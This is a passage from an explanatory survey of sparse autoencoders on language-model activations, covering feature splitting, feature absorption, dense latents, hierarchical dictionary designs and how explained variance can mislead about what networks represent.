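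As a null baseline, Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs whose atoms stayed fixed at random directions. These gave much less control than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences, but about as much as SAEs trained on web text. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the web-text SAEs, because they have to cover far more than one type of sentence and the researchers didn't tune them exhaustively.

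They also tried other sets of attributes, including one that combined each name with its position, so that "Mary, occurring once and first" had a different vector from "Mary, occurring once and second". Its reconstructions were almost the same as those from the original set. The combined vectors can imitate the separate ones if each includes half of the vector for position, and the directions Makelov and colleagues found were close to this arrangement. This is the feature fallacy in a real network, since we can't tell from the reconstructions whether GPT-2 represents names and positions separately or together.

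Another set of features used the first, second and third names in the sentence, but did not approximate the model's behaviour well. It contains all the information in the original attributes, because the third name is the repeated one and comparing it with the first shows the order. But a sum of vectors can't express that comparison. The test is therefore not trivial, since a plausible set of features can fail it despite containing complete information about the relevant names.

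The attention head that Makelov and colleagues studied most closely also shows the danger of judging features by their size. Removing either the name that occurs once or the repeated name from the head's activations changed GPT-2's preference by about the same amount. But the vectors for the name that occurs once are slightly longer, and SAEs trained on the head learned a recognisable latent for almost every such name. They never learned more than 22 for the repeated name, across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties. When the researchers shrank the longer vectors, the SAEs learned latents for more of the repeated names.

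### Which properties survive reconstruction

The variance that an imperfect reconstruction explains doesn't determine which properties a probe can read from it. In the 100-number example, a reconstruction that loses the first number and one that loses the second both explain 99% of the variance, but a probe can't read the first property from one or the second from the other. A reconstruction could completely lose any 20 properties and still explain 80% of the variance.

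Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this problem for SAEs. (The "decoder" in the title is a linear probe, not the part of the SAE that rebuilds activations.) For any set of activations $X$, with one row for each of $n$ inputs, there is a matrix that turns a list of target values into the predictions of the best ridge probe:

$$K_X = X(X^{\top}X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}$$

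Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Deshpande computes the same matrix for the reconstructions, $\hat X$, and measures the total squared difference between the two matrices. A small difference means that newly trained probes would make nearly the same predictions from the reconstructions as from the original activations, on average across all possible targets.

Deshpande proved that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same $L_0$ while each preserves a property that the other distorts. The two measures also charge very differently for leaving something out. Suppose a reconstruction may keep only a limited number of perpendicular directions, and let $\sigma^2$ be the total squared size of the activations along one of them. Leaving it out adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared error, but it adds only

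$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\lambda}\right)^2$$

to the difference between probes. With $n\lambda = 1$, a direction with $\sigma^2 = 100$ costs ten times as much squared error as one with $\sigma^2 = 10$, but only 19% more in lost readability. Once a probe can read a direction well, extra variance hardly matters.

Both measures still rank the directions in the same order in this simplified setting. The order can change if researchers weight some properties more than others. Deshpande tried this on artificial data, giving extra weight to a group of weak features. The resulting SAEs distorted readouts of those features 25% less than ordinary SAEs did, with no visible loss in reconstruction.

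Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 small, each SAE with 16,384 latents and about 32 active at a time. The two SAEs in each pair differed only in whether the difference between probes was added to the usual training loss, with all targets weighted equally. The added term reduced the distortion of probes on held-out text by 10.6% to 11.4%, while reconstruction error stayed within 0.3% of the ordinary SAE's. A researcher looking only at explained variance would have judged the two SAEs in each pair equivalent.

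The improvement was not uniform. Across thousands of random targets, the new SAEs did clearly better on 67% to 69% and the old ones on 9% to 10%. With the new reconstructions, GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to normal, but its accuracy on sentences like the one about Mary and John was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the old ones. In another language model, Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents were slightly worse at recognising concepts with the new SAE. The evidence comes from one layer of GPT-2 and one pair of SAEs for Pythia, but it shows that readable information, behaviour and recognisable latents don't necessarily improve together.

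Probes also miss one kind of error completely. Deshpande proved that $K_X$ depends only on the products $XX^{\top}$, which compare the activations for different inputs, so rotating or reflecting every activation leaves it unchanged. If a faulty reconstruction reversed the sign of every activation, newly trained probes would do exactly as well as before. For activations that average zero, the explained variance would be −3, and the later layers would receive the negative of their normal input. The encoding score is much stricter here, but only because nobody refits a map from the reconstruction to the activation before scoring it. If someone did, a linear regression would reverse the signs again.

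### When predicting activations is the stricter test

Whether encoding is stricter than probing depends on how researchers set up the test.

| | Encoding is stricter | The tests are about equal | Encoding is laxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the features | Researchers, from a hypothesis | Researchers, who name one property | A training procedure, from the activations |
| Number of features | Far fewer than inputs or dimensions | One | As many as needed to fit |
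| Map to activations | Linear | Linear in both directions | Flexible, or linear from a dictionary that covers the space |
| Test data | New inputs that differ in kind | The same new inputs for both tests | Inputs used for fitting |

For a single attribute, Makelov and colleagues state the equality precisely. With unlimited data, the average activation is the same for every value of the attribute exactly when the best linear probe, trained by logistic regression, does no better than ignoring the activation. For example, the attribute could be whether exactly one of the first two properties holds in the 100-number activation. The average activation is zero either way, so the attribute explains none of the variance, and logistic regression can't use the activation to predict it. If both maps can be arbitrarily flexible, the tests are also equal, but less usefully, because each can succeed on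 almost anything.

Predicting activations is a stricter test than probing when researchers want to explain most of the activation with a small set of features, or compare that set with a rival. In the 100-number example, no linear combination of 99 yes-or-no properties can reach a score of 1. Requiring only a low but significant score is no stricter than probing, as the decimal digits show. Features written by hand are also not necessarily chosen in advance. Makelov and colleagues considered several sets of attributes before settling on one, which is a mild form of fitting, although they tried few sets and had an independent reason for their choice.

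Held-out data can be new recordings of the same inputs or recordings of new inputs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a probe can tell one photograph of a cat from one of a dog using responses from the retina, even when it is tested on new recordings, because any two images produce different responses there. To support a claim about cats and dogs in general, the test images must show different animals from the training images. Encoding tests also need new inputs, especially for neural networks, where measuring the same input twice gives identical results.

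Encoding is a less strict test than probing when the features come from the activations themselves. A dictionary made from the coordinate axes and their negatives reconstructs every activation exactly, even when a linear probe can't read the property of interest from those activations. An SAE's sparsity limit prevents this, so its reconstruction score can still be a demanding test of structure in the activations. But that score is a weaker test of any particular hypothesis than a prediction from features chosen beforehand, because training can replace a feature that fits badly with another feature or with several narrower ones.

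## Do larger dictionaries find new features or divide old ones?

Explained variance rises as an SAE gets more latents. The added latents might represent features that the smaller dictionary missed, in which case the gain is evidence that the network represents more than the smaller dictionary contained. Or they might divide or combine features the smaller dictionary already had, so explained variance can rise without any new features.

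*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second possibility with coloured shapes. In its example, a network has a direction for each of three colours and each of three shapes. A small SAE has six latents, one per direction, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE has nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and uses one.

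Now suppose that only one latent can be active at a time, the six directions are perpendicular and equally long, and all nine combinations are equally common. The small SAE can get the colour right and use the average for the shape, which explains half of the variance. The larger SAE explains all of it, although both dictionaries describe the same three colours and three shapes.

### Feature splitting

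Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) saw larger dictionaries divide features in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the first large studies of SAEs on a language model. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer transformer whose activations had 512 numbers. In the smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, one latent was active on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three covered the same text, and with 16,384 there were many more. The researchers called this *feature splitting*.

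Of the three base64 latents, one was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they noticed that the strings that activated it decoded to ordinary text. Latents could also merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the splits didn't always form a tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". In their account, many of these features lie close together, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broader latent. If so, larger dictionaries get closer to what the network represents, and their higher explained variance measures real progress.

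Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, described a larger dictionary with over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Till suggested that the network might have one feature for "the" and one for each context, such as mathematics or physics, rather than a separate feature for each latent, and that the SAE combines them so that it can use one active latent instead of two.

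An SAE can also learn combined latents instead of latents for rare features. Suppose every feature has length 1 and the SAE's loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent. A latent for a missing feature replaces a squared error of 1 with a penalty of λ, so it reduces the loss by 1 − λ whenever the feature occurs. A latent for a combination of two features that the SAE already has replaces two active latents with one, so it reduces the loss by λ whenever the two features occur together. If λ is 0.1 and the pair occurs in 5% of inputs, the combined latent reduces the average loss by 0.005, which is more than the reduction from learning any missing feature that occurs in fewer than 1 in 180 inputs.

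Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, showed that this happens in toy models. The clusters of similar atoms in language-model dictionaries don't show whether it happens there too, because atoms would be similar either if the network's own features lay close together or if the atoms all contained the direction for "the".

### When a combined latent shortens the description

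Counting bits instead of active latents removes some of the incentive to combine features. Ayonrinde and colleagues showed this with two concepts, A and B, each either present or absent. One SAE has a latent for each concept, and another has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together. The two SAEs reconstruct identically, but the second never has more than one latent active.

If A and B each occur with probability 0.1, the first SAE has an $L_0$ of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The second uses one latent instead of two when both concepts occur, so its $L_0$ is 0.2 minus the probability that they occur together. The second SAE therefore has a lower $L_0$ if A and B ever occur together.

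If the sender codes each latent separately, transmitting whether a latent with probability $p$ is active takes on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The first SAE therefore needs 2 × H(0.1) = 0.94 bits per input. If A and B occur together with probability 0.05, each of the three latents in the second SAE is active with probability 0.05, and the total is 3 × H(0.05) = 0.86 bits. If A and B are independent, they occur together with probability 0.01, and the total is 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.95 bits.

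| A and B together | $L_0$, two latents | $L_0$, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The third latent starts to save bits when the concepts occur together in about 2.5% of inputs, or a quarter of the inputs that contain A. Minimising description length would therefore stop an SAE from combining unrelated concepts, but not from combining concepts that often occur together. "The" and mathematical prose are roughly independent, so they would probably not get a joint latent, whereas *Albert* and *Einstein* would. Whether that joint latent is a mistake depends on how the network represents the name, which description length doesn't measure.

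### Feature absorption

Some concepts never occur without a broader one. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with one latent for "short" and another for "starts with S" would always have both active on that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that SAEs instead add the "starts with S" direction to the atom for "short" and switch off the "starts with S" latent for that word. They call this *feature absorption*.

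Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors representing the broad and narrow features. With full absorption, the encoder computes the two latents by taking the dot product of the activation with $f_1 - f_2$ and with $f_2$, and the corresponding atoms are $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$. When only the broad feature is present, the activation is $f_1$, so the first latent is 1, the second is 0, and the output is $f_1$. When both features are present, the activation is $f_1 + f_2$, so the first latent is 1 − 1 = 0, the second is 1, and the output is $f_1 + f_2$. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, with only one latent active.

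Chanin and colleagues proved that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. Their proof lets the absorbing atom grow longer than 1. Training usually holds its length at 1, so the latent has to be larger to compensate. Absorption then still lowers the penalty on each input with both features, but by 0.59 instead of 1.

They also trained an SAE on artificial data in which the broad feature occurred in 25% of inputs and the narrow one in 5%, always together with the broad one. The SAE learned the absorbed solution, but it recovered both features when they occurred independently. A weaker form of absorption appeared when the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't need a perfect hierarchy.

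Absorption needs no extra latent, whereas representing "A and B" separately needs a third, and counting bits doesn't prevent absorption. In the artificial data, absorption lowers the combined $L_0$ of the two latents from 0.30 to 0.25 and shortens their description from 1.10 to 1.01 bits. It stops giving a shorter description only with a hierarchical code, which sends the narrow latent only when the broad one is active. This code shortens the description of the unabsorbed version to 0.99 bits.

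In Gemma 2 2B, one SAE with 16,000 latents had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for the word itself was active instead. The atom for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe used to recognise an initial S, about a fifth of the cosine for the "starts with S" atom. But the "short" latent's activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

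Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on this contribution when asked for the word's first letter. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S over other letters. After they removed the probe's direction from the atom, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the latent mattered for spelling only because of what it had absorbed.

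Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds for Gemma and others for Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where the broad latent is only weakened, or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also covers only the first letters of words, and in Gemma it works only up to layer 17, after which the model has moved the spelling information to later words.

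"A is for Absorption" distinguishes absorption from harmless splitting. In another Gemma SAE, the feature "starts with L" had split into two latents, one for capital L and one for lowercase. Together they identified words beginning with L much better than either did alone, and anyone looking for the feature could find both. An absorbed feature is harder to recover because its latent fails to fire on some words it should cover, and these exceptions follow no obvious rule. Explained variance can't be used to tell the two cases apart, since the reconstruction can be equally good in both.

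Researchers can't avoid these problems just by making SAEs less sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs mix features when $L_0$ is too high as well as when it is too low.

### How one feature can use up millions of latents

A feature that varies continuously can be divided in many more ways. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle. With four latents, each was active on a wide arc. Increasing the number to 24 narrowed the arcs and slightly lowered the loss. An SAE could use dozens of latents on this single feature before the loss levelled off.

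To see what this means for a whole network, they treated training as a problem of sharing out $N$ latents among features. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving $n$ latents to a feature reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. A large α means that frequencies fall quickly from common features to rare ones. A small β means that the loss on each feature falls slowly, so that adding more latents to it remains worthwhile for longer. The lowest total loss comes from giving feature $i$ a number of latents proportional to

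$$i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If β is smaller than α, the exponent is steeper than −1. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, so the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, multiplying the number of latents by ten would multiply the number of features found by only five.

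In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature continuous, and every other feature needed just one latent. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used about 97 million latents on the continuous one. The next feature to be learned was about 5 billion times rarer than the continuous one, so even a tiny improvement on the continuous feature reduced the loss more than learning the new one.

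The loss follows a power law in both regimes, with exponent α in one and β in the other, so a smooth scaling curve for an SAE is not evidence that its new latents represent new features.

Michaud and colleagues doubt that real SAEs waste latents on this scale for several reasons, mainly because their circle had a fixed radius, whereas real features also vary in strength. When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension of the feature. These SAEs had probably learned one latent for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half, the same construction that can rebuild any activation without sparsity. But in higher dimensions, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on hollow spheres of fixed radius, with β at about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions.

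If thousands of latents shared one low-dimensional feature, many of their atoms would be nearly parallel, but few were in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE with 262,000 latents, some atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in each of these pairs the neighbour was never active in 250 million tokens. More atoms had very close neighbours in the image network Inception-v1, although these could be duplicates.

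The evidence on α is weaker. Michaud and colleagues ranked Gemma latents by how often they were active and found that frequency fell as rank to the power −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in another. They infer that α might be 0.5 to 0.7, which would exceed the measured β. But in their model this power is −(1 + α), so α would be negative and the SAEs would be in the harmless regime. Neither estimate of α is reliable, because dividing a common feature among many latents makes each latent active less often, which flattens the curve.

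### Sorting the latents of larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether an SAE could find *canonical units*, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete, and impossible to break down further. They compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304 latents.

Their first method, *stitching*, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. The reconstruction error should fall if the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the combined reconstruction then includes it twice. To sort thousands of latents at once, they counted a latent as new if its atom had a cosine below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller dictionary. They treated the rest as refinements of existing latents.

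In the next size up from the 768-latent SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were new. Between SAEs of the same size, only 6% of latents were new, so differences between training runs can't explain most of the new latents. One new latent was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE had no similar latent, and its error was 22% higher on inputs where the new latent was active than on other inputs.

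Adding all 657 new latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so the new latents accounted for roughly half of the improvement. The rest came from replacing groups of old latents with their refined versions, which also almost always reduced $L_0$. At these sizes, a larger dictionary both finds new features and divides old ones.

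The division into halves is approximate, partly because adding the new latents also raised $L_0$, and a higher $L_0$ by itself makes a lower error easier to reach. The count of new latents is even less certain, because the rule can count a combination of existing features as new. For example, an atom that combines three perpendicular features in equal amounts has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them. The fall in error is better evidence of new features, since adding a combination to an SAE that already has its parts would normally raise the error.

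For their second method, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the atoms of another SAE. This *meta-SAE* approximated each of the 49,152 atoms by combining about four from its own dictionary of 2,304. It broke the atom for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. To check such interpretations, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of an atom's parts and asked it to choose the matching atom from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

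The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the atoms. Fletcher and colleagues proved a limit for noise which implies that a dictionary of this size could explain only about 10% of the variance in random directions, or slightly more if researchers scored it on the directions they fitted it to. The atoms therefore clearly share parts. These parts resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with those atoms made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate.

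Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often combinations and that no single dictionary size gives canonical units. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Their evidence against completeness is strong for the smaller dictionaries. Their evidence that the larger latents are merely combinations is weaker, because 45% of the variance in the atoms remains unexplained. Some of that variance could distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists, and a language model would need that distinction to predict the word "relativity".

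### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

If SAEs absorb broad features because keeping them active requires an extra latent, a different training objective could penalize absorption too. *Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, do this by nesting several dictionaries inside one another. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) required the first group of latents to reconstruct the activation alone, the first two groups to reconstruct it together, and so on up to the full dictionary.

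Suppose the first group has a latent for "starts with S" and the second has one for "short". If the first latent doesn't activate on "short", the first group's reconstruction lacks the S direction for that word, and the training loss rises. An ordinary SAE wouldn't have this added loss, because the full dictionary could still reconstruct the activation perfectly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka SAEs do well on several benchmarks, but that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

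*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) made the hierarchy explicit by giving each latent below the top level a parent and allowing the latent to be active only when its parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must also reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. During training, the method periodically moves latents that are never active to parents that need more children.

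A child latent isn't necessarily a special case of its parent just because the parent is active too. One latent in a Tree SAE was active on words such as "today", "weekdays" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties looked like its child. Cao and colleagues therefore also trained a probe to detect each child, and required the atoms of both parent and child to be among the five that best matched the probe's direction. Far more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in other SAEs, though this comparison favours Tree SAEs because their training encourages the same alignment.

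Restrictions like these should lower explained variance, if anything. If the search for active atoms is perfect, the best unrestricted dictionary is at least as good as the best one that has to form a tree. But when Cao and colleagues compared four designs on GPT-2 small, each with about 24,000 latents, the Tree SAE explained more variance than both a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE. A better encoder could explain this, since an ordinary SAE can't make a child's activation depend on whether its parent is active. The drawback was that the Tree SAE had more latents that were never active.

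The fourth design chooses its active atoms by greedy search. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) developed it in *From Flat to Hierarchical* to recover hierarchies, and it did so on artificial data. On GPT-2, it had the best reconstruction of the four designs but split and absorbed features more than the plain TopK SAE. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs split and absorbed features less than TopK. Choosing the design by explained variance would therefore have favored the one that divided features the most.

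### Telling a finer feature from a combination

Even when a dictionary divides a feature, the network might divide it the same way. Bricken and colleagues' small dictionaries had latents that were active on a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. Their larger dictionaries had many latents for P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues give this as an example of undesirable splitting, which uses up latents without explaining more. Bricken and colleagues see it as an improvement because the network needs to predict different continuations of P in different contexts, and the finer latents have correspondingly different effects on its output.

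The base64 latents support the second view. The one for digits made another digit much less likely to come next. This reflects the tokenizer, which normally combines two digits in a row into one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. Nobody had looked for this distinction, and the single base64 latent in the smallest dictionary didn't show it.

Different effects on the output aren't conclusive, however, because latents that simply combine "the" with "mathematics" and "the" with "physics" would also make different words likely. Till proposed checking whether the atom for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly a weighted sum of the atoms for "the" and for mathematical prose. He also suggested penalising similar atoms during training, reasoning that this would badly hurt reconstruction if the network's own features lay close together. When a reader tried the penalty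 on a one-layer model, the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same $L_0$. This result mildly supports Till, but it comes from a single quick experiment.

A weighted sum can match an atom closely and still miss a part that later layers use. In the toy case with four words, the activation for *dogs* is (4, 2, 1). The animal and plural directions add up to (4, 2, 0), which leaves (0, 0, 1), or about 5% of the squared length. If later layers use the third number, a latent for *dogs* has information that the "animal" and "plural" latents lack; otherwise it is only a combination of the two.

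Researchers could run the same test on a real network by replacing each added atom with its best approximation from a few atoms in the smaller dictionary. Any gain in explained variance that remains after the replacement comes from recombining old features. To find out whether the rest of the gain matters to the network, they would compare the model's loss with and without the replacement on inputs where the added atom is active.

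## Do latents that are active most of the time defeat the sparsity limit?

A limit on $L_0$ restricts how many latents are active on average, but not how evenly the activity is spread among them. If latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of inputs, then

$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

One latent that is active on every input adds 1 to this sum, the same as the combined total for a thousand latents that are each active on one input in a thousand. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a penalty on $L_0$ therefore does little to prevent *dense latents*, usually defined as latents active on more than 10% of inputs. TopK SAEs also allow dense latents, since one latent can be among the $k$ largest on every input.

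The dictionary with two latents for each coordinate, one per sign, needs too many active latents to rebuild a whole activation, but it needs far fewer if it covers only a few directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 perpendicular directions hold 40% of the variance. Twenty latents in 10 opposite pairs can rebuild those directions exactly, with one latent per pair active at a time. They add 0.40 to the explained variance and 10 to $L_0$, and they would do so even if the activations were Gaussian noise with those variances. If the whole SAE has an explained variance of 0.80 and an $L_0$ of 50, half of that explained variance involves no sparse structure.

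Principal component analysis (PCA) would get the same 0.40 from its first 10 components, and no other 10 fixed directions explain more. The natural comparison for an SAE with $k$ active latents is therefore PCA with $k$ components, because anything more the SAE explains must come from using different directions on different inputs.

### SAEs compared with principal components

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, made this comparison on nine language models. They first had to deal with an extreme imbalance. At the middle layer, the first principal component alone held between 69% and 99.9% of the variance, because a few coordinates take enormous values on a small share of tokens. If an SAE rebuilds that component almost perfectly, and the component's share of the variance is $w$, then

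$$\text{unexplained share overall} \approx (1-w) \times \text{unexplained share outside the component}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.9989, so the other variance is only 0.0011 of the total. An SAE left 33% of that other variance unexplained, which is about 0.0004 of the total, so its explained variance was 0.9996.

Delisle and Tan therefore compared the methods on the variance outside the first component. Ordinary PCA used the next 64 components on every token, while an adaptive version chose for each token the 64 components with the largest values. The SAEs had 64 active latents.

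| Explained variance outside the first component | PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The SAEs did better on all nine models, even though they also had to use some of their active latents for the first component. Opposite pairs on fixed directions can't explain this, since they could at best match ordinary PCA. But the gap doesn't prove that there are sparse features, because an overcomplete dictionary can also outperform PCA on Gaussian noise with the same covariance.

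### What dense latents represent

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, applied the 10% threshold to Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Their counts imply that the SAE at the last layer, layer 25, had roughly 105 dense latents. These make up less than 1% of the dictionary but together contribute at least 10 to $L_0$.

Most of the densest latents came in opposite pairs. For each pair of latents, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine between the two encoder directions by the cosine between the two atoms. This product is close to 1 if both cosines are close to −1. Most latents active on more than 30% of inputs had a partner for which the product was above 0.9. The same trend appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

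To find out whether training creates dense latents regardless of the activations, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the layer-25 activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, and the results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Dense latents therefore depend on something specific in the activations, but it need not be meaningful. If a few directions of high-variance noise had produced the dense latents, removing those directions would probably have eliminated the latents too.

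Better evidence comes from what the latents do. Sun and colleagues sorted them into six kinds:

| Kind | What the latents track | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text throughout |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which word comes next | About 40% of dense latents at layer 25 |
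| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | About 20% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Mainly early layers |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Typically one opposite pair |

Two of these groups passed causal tests. One nullspace pair closely tracked the uncertainty of the model's next-word predictions, and removing its direction made those predictions more certain. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the step that rescales activations, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust the confidence of its predictions through that step.

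One context-binding latent was active on facts about casinos in one text and on healthcare in another. When Sun and colleagues pushed activations towards one latent in a pair, Gemma's continuation often moved towards whatever that latent had been active on earlier in the same text. A language model judged 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when comparing them with examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% unclear when the examples came from other texts. The researchers suggest that these directions track the active topic without a fixed meaning, though they can't rule out an abstract meaning that nobody has identified.

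The share of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. They spanned one subspace in layers 0 to 4, another in layers 10 to 22, and a third at the end. Apart from the pair aligned with the first principal component, dense latents did not lie mainly within the top five components, so the invented example above, in which dense latents simply copy PCA, is too simple for Gemma. More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and Sun and colleagues think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

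### Artifacts or real signals

Gao and colleagues had proposed a less favourable explanation for opposite pairs. In their SAEs for GPT-2 small, the less dense latent of a pair always seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that training had gone wrong and that this latent existed to cancel mistaken activity in its partner, which would require both to be active at once. But according to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, most dense latents have an opposite partner that is never active at the same time. This is hard to reconcile with the conjecture, at least for the SAEs that paper studied.

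Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, instead attributes the pairs to the training objective, using a model in which all the data lie along one line. To see why a pair can be better, suppose a coordinate is equally often −3, −1, 1 and 3. Latents can't be negative, so a single latent has to take the values 0, 2, 4 and 6 while the decoder subtracts 3. Its average size is 3. With an opposite pair, the active latent has size 3, 1, 1 and 3, for an average of 2, so the penalty on the sum of sizes is lower. Limiting $L_0$ can also favour the pair, because leaving both latents off when the coordinate is near its average adds little error.

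On this account, the signal is in the network, but the SAE splits it into two latents. Gao and colleagues' observations fit this. Across SAEs trained in different ways, one of the two densest latents was always increasingly active later in the text (on about 40% of tokens), and the other was more active earlier (about 35%). Position in the text is a real quantity that every token has, so a sparse code describes it badly.

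Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) add some informal support from a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but predicts a network component's output from its input. The researchers found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest of its 30 million features, including features for commas, newlines and content words. They had expected such a large dictionary to split dense features into sparser ones. They found no opposite pairs, but noted there was no reason to expect them in a transcoder.

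Even if the signals are real, the individual latents may be the wrong description of them. In the workshop paper, different training runs produced the same dense subspace but different latents within it. This is another example of the feature fallacy, and counting active features hardly helps when all of them are active most of the time.

### Penalising or separating dense latents

If dense latents were propping up the score, training an SAE without them should cost a lot of explained variance. Smith and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency:

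$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the frequency at which the added term equals the ordinary one. With $p_0$ at 0.1, the penalty rises by 10% for a latent active on 1% of inputs and becomes six times as large for one active on half of them.

On Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents, the new penalty largely eliminated dense latents. Reconstruction at a given $L_0$ was only slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty and compared well with TopK SAEs. This suggests that sparser latents can explain most of the variance that the dense ones had explained.

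Smith and colleagues caution that the penalty may just divide each dense latent into several less frequent ones. For example, an SAE could replace a latent active on 40% of inputs with five copies, each active on a different 8%. The reconstruction and $L_0$ would stay the same, but each copy would be below the 10% threshold. With $p_0$ at 0.1, the penalty would fall from 2.0 to 0.72.

A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, where the researchers describe the penalty, objected that it has no principled basis and might break up subspaces that really are dense. The reader contrasted it with minimising description length, and the two do treat dense latents differently. If each latent is coded separately, identifying one that is active on half of all inputs takes 2 bits per activation, while identifying one that is active on one input in a thousand takes 11.4.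 Minimising description length therefore penalises dense latents less than counting active latents does. The researchers agreed that the harmful splitting was plausible and called the penalty a proof of concept.

Google DeepMind nevertheless used a frequency penalty for its next public collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent that was active more than 10% of the time. Google DeepMind also changed the training loss in other ways, so a comparison with the first Gemma Scope can't isolate the penalty's downsides.

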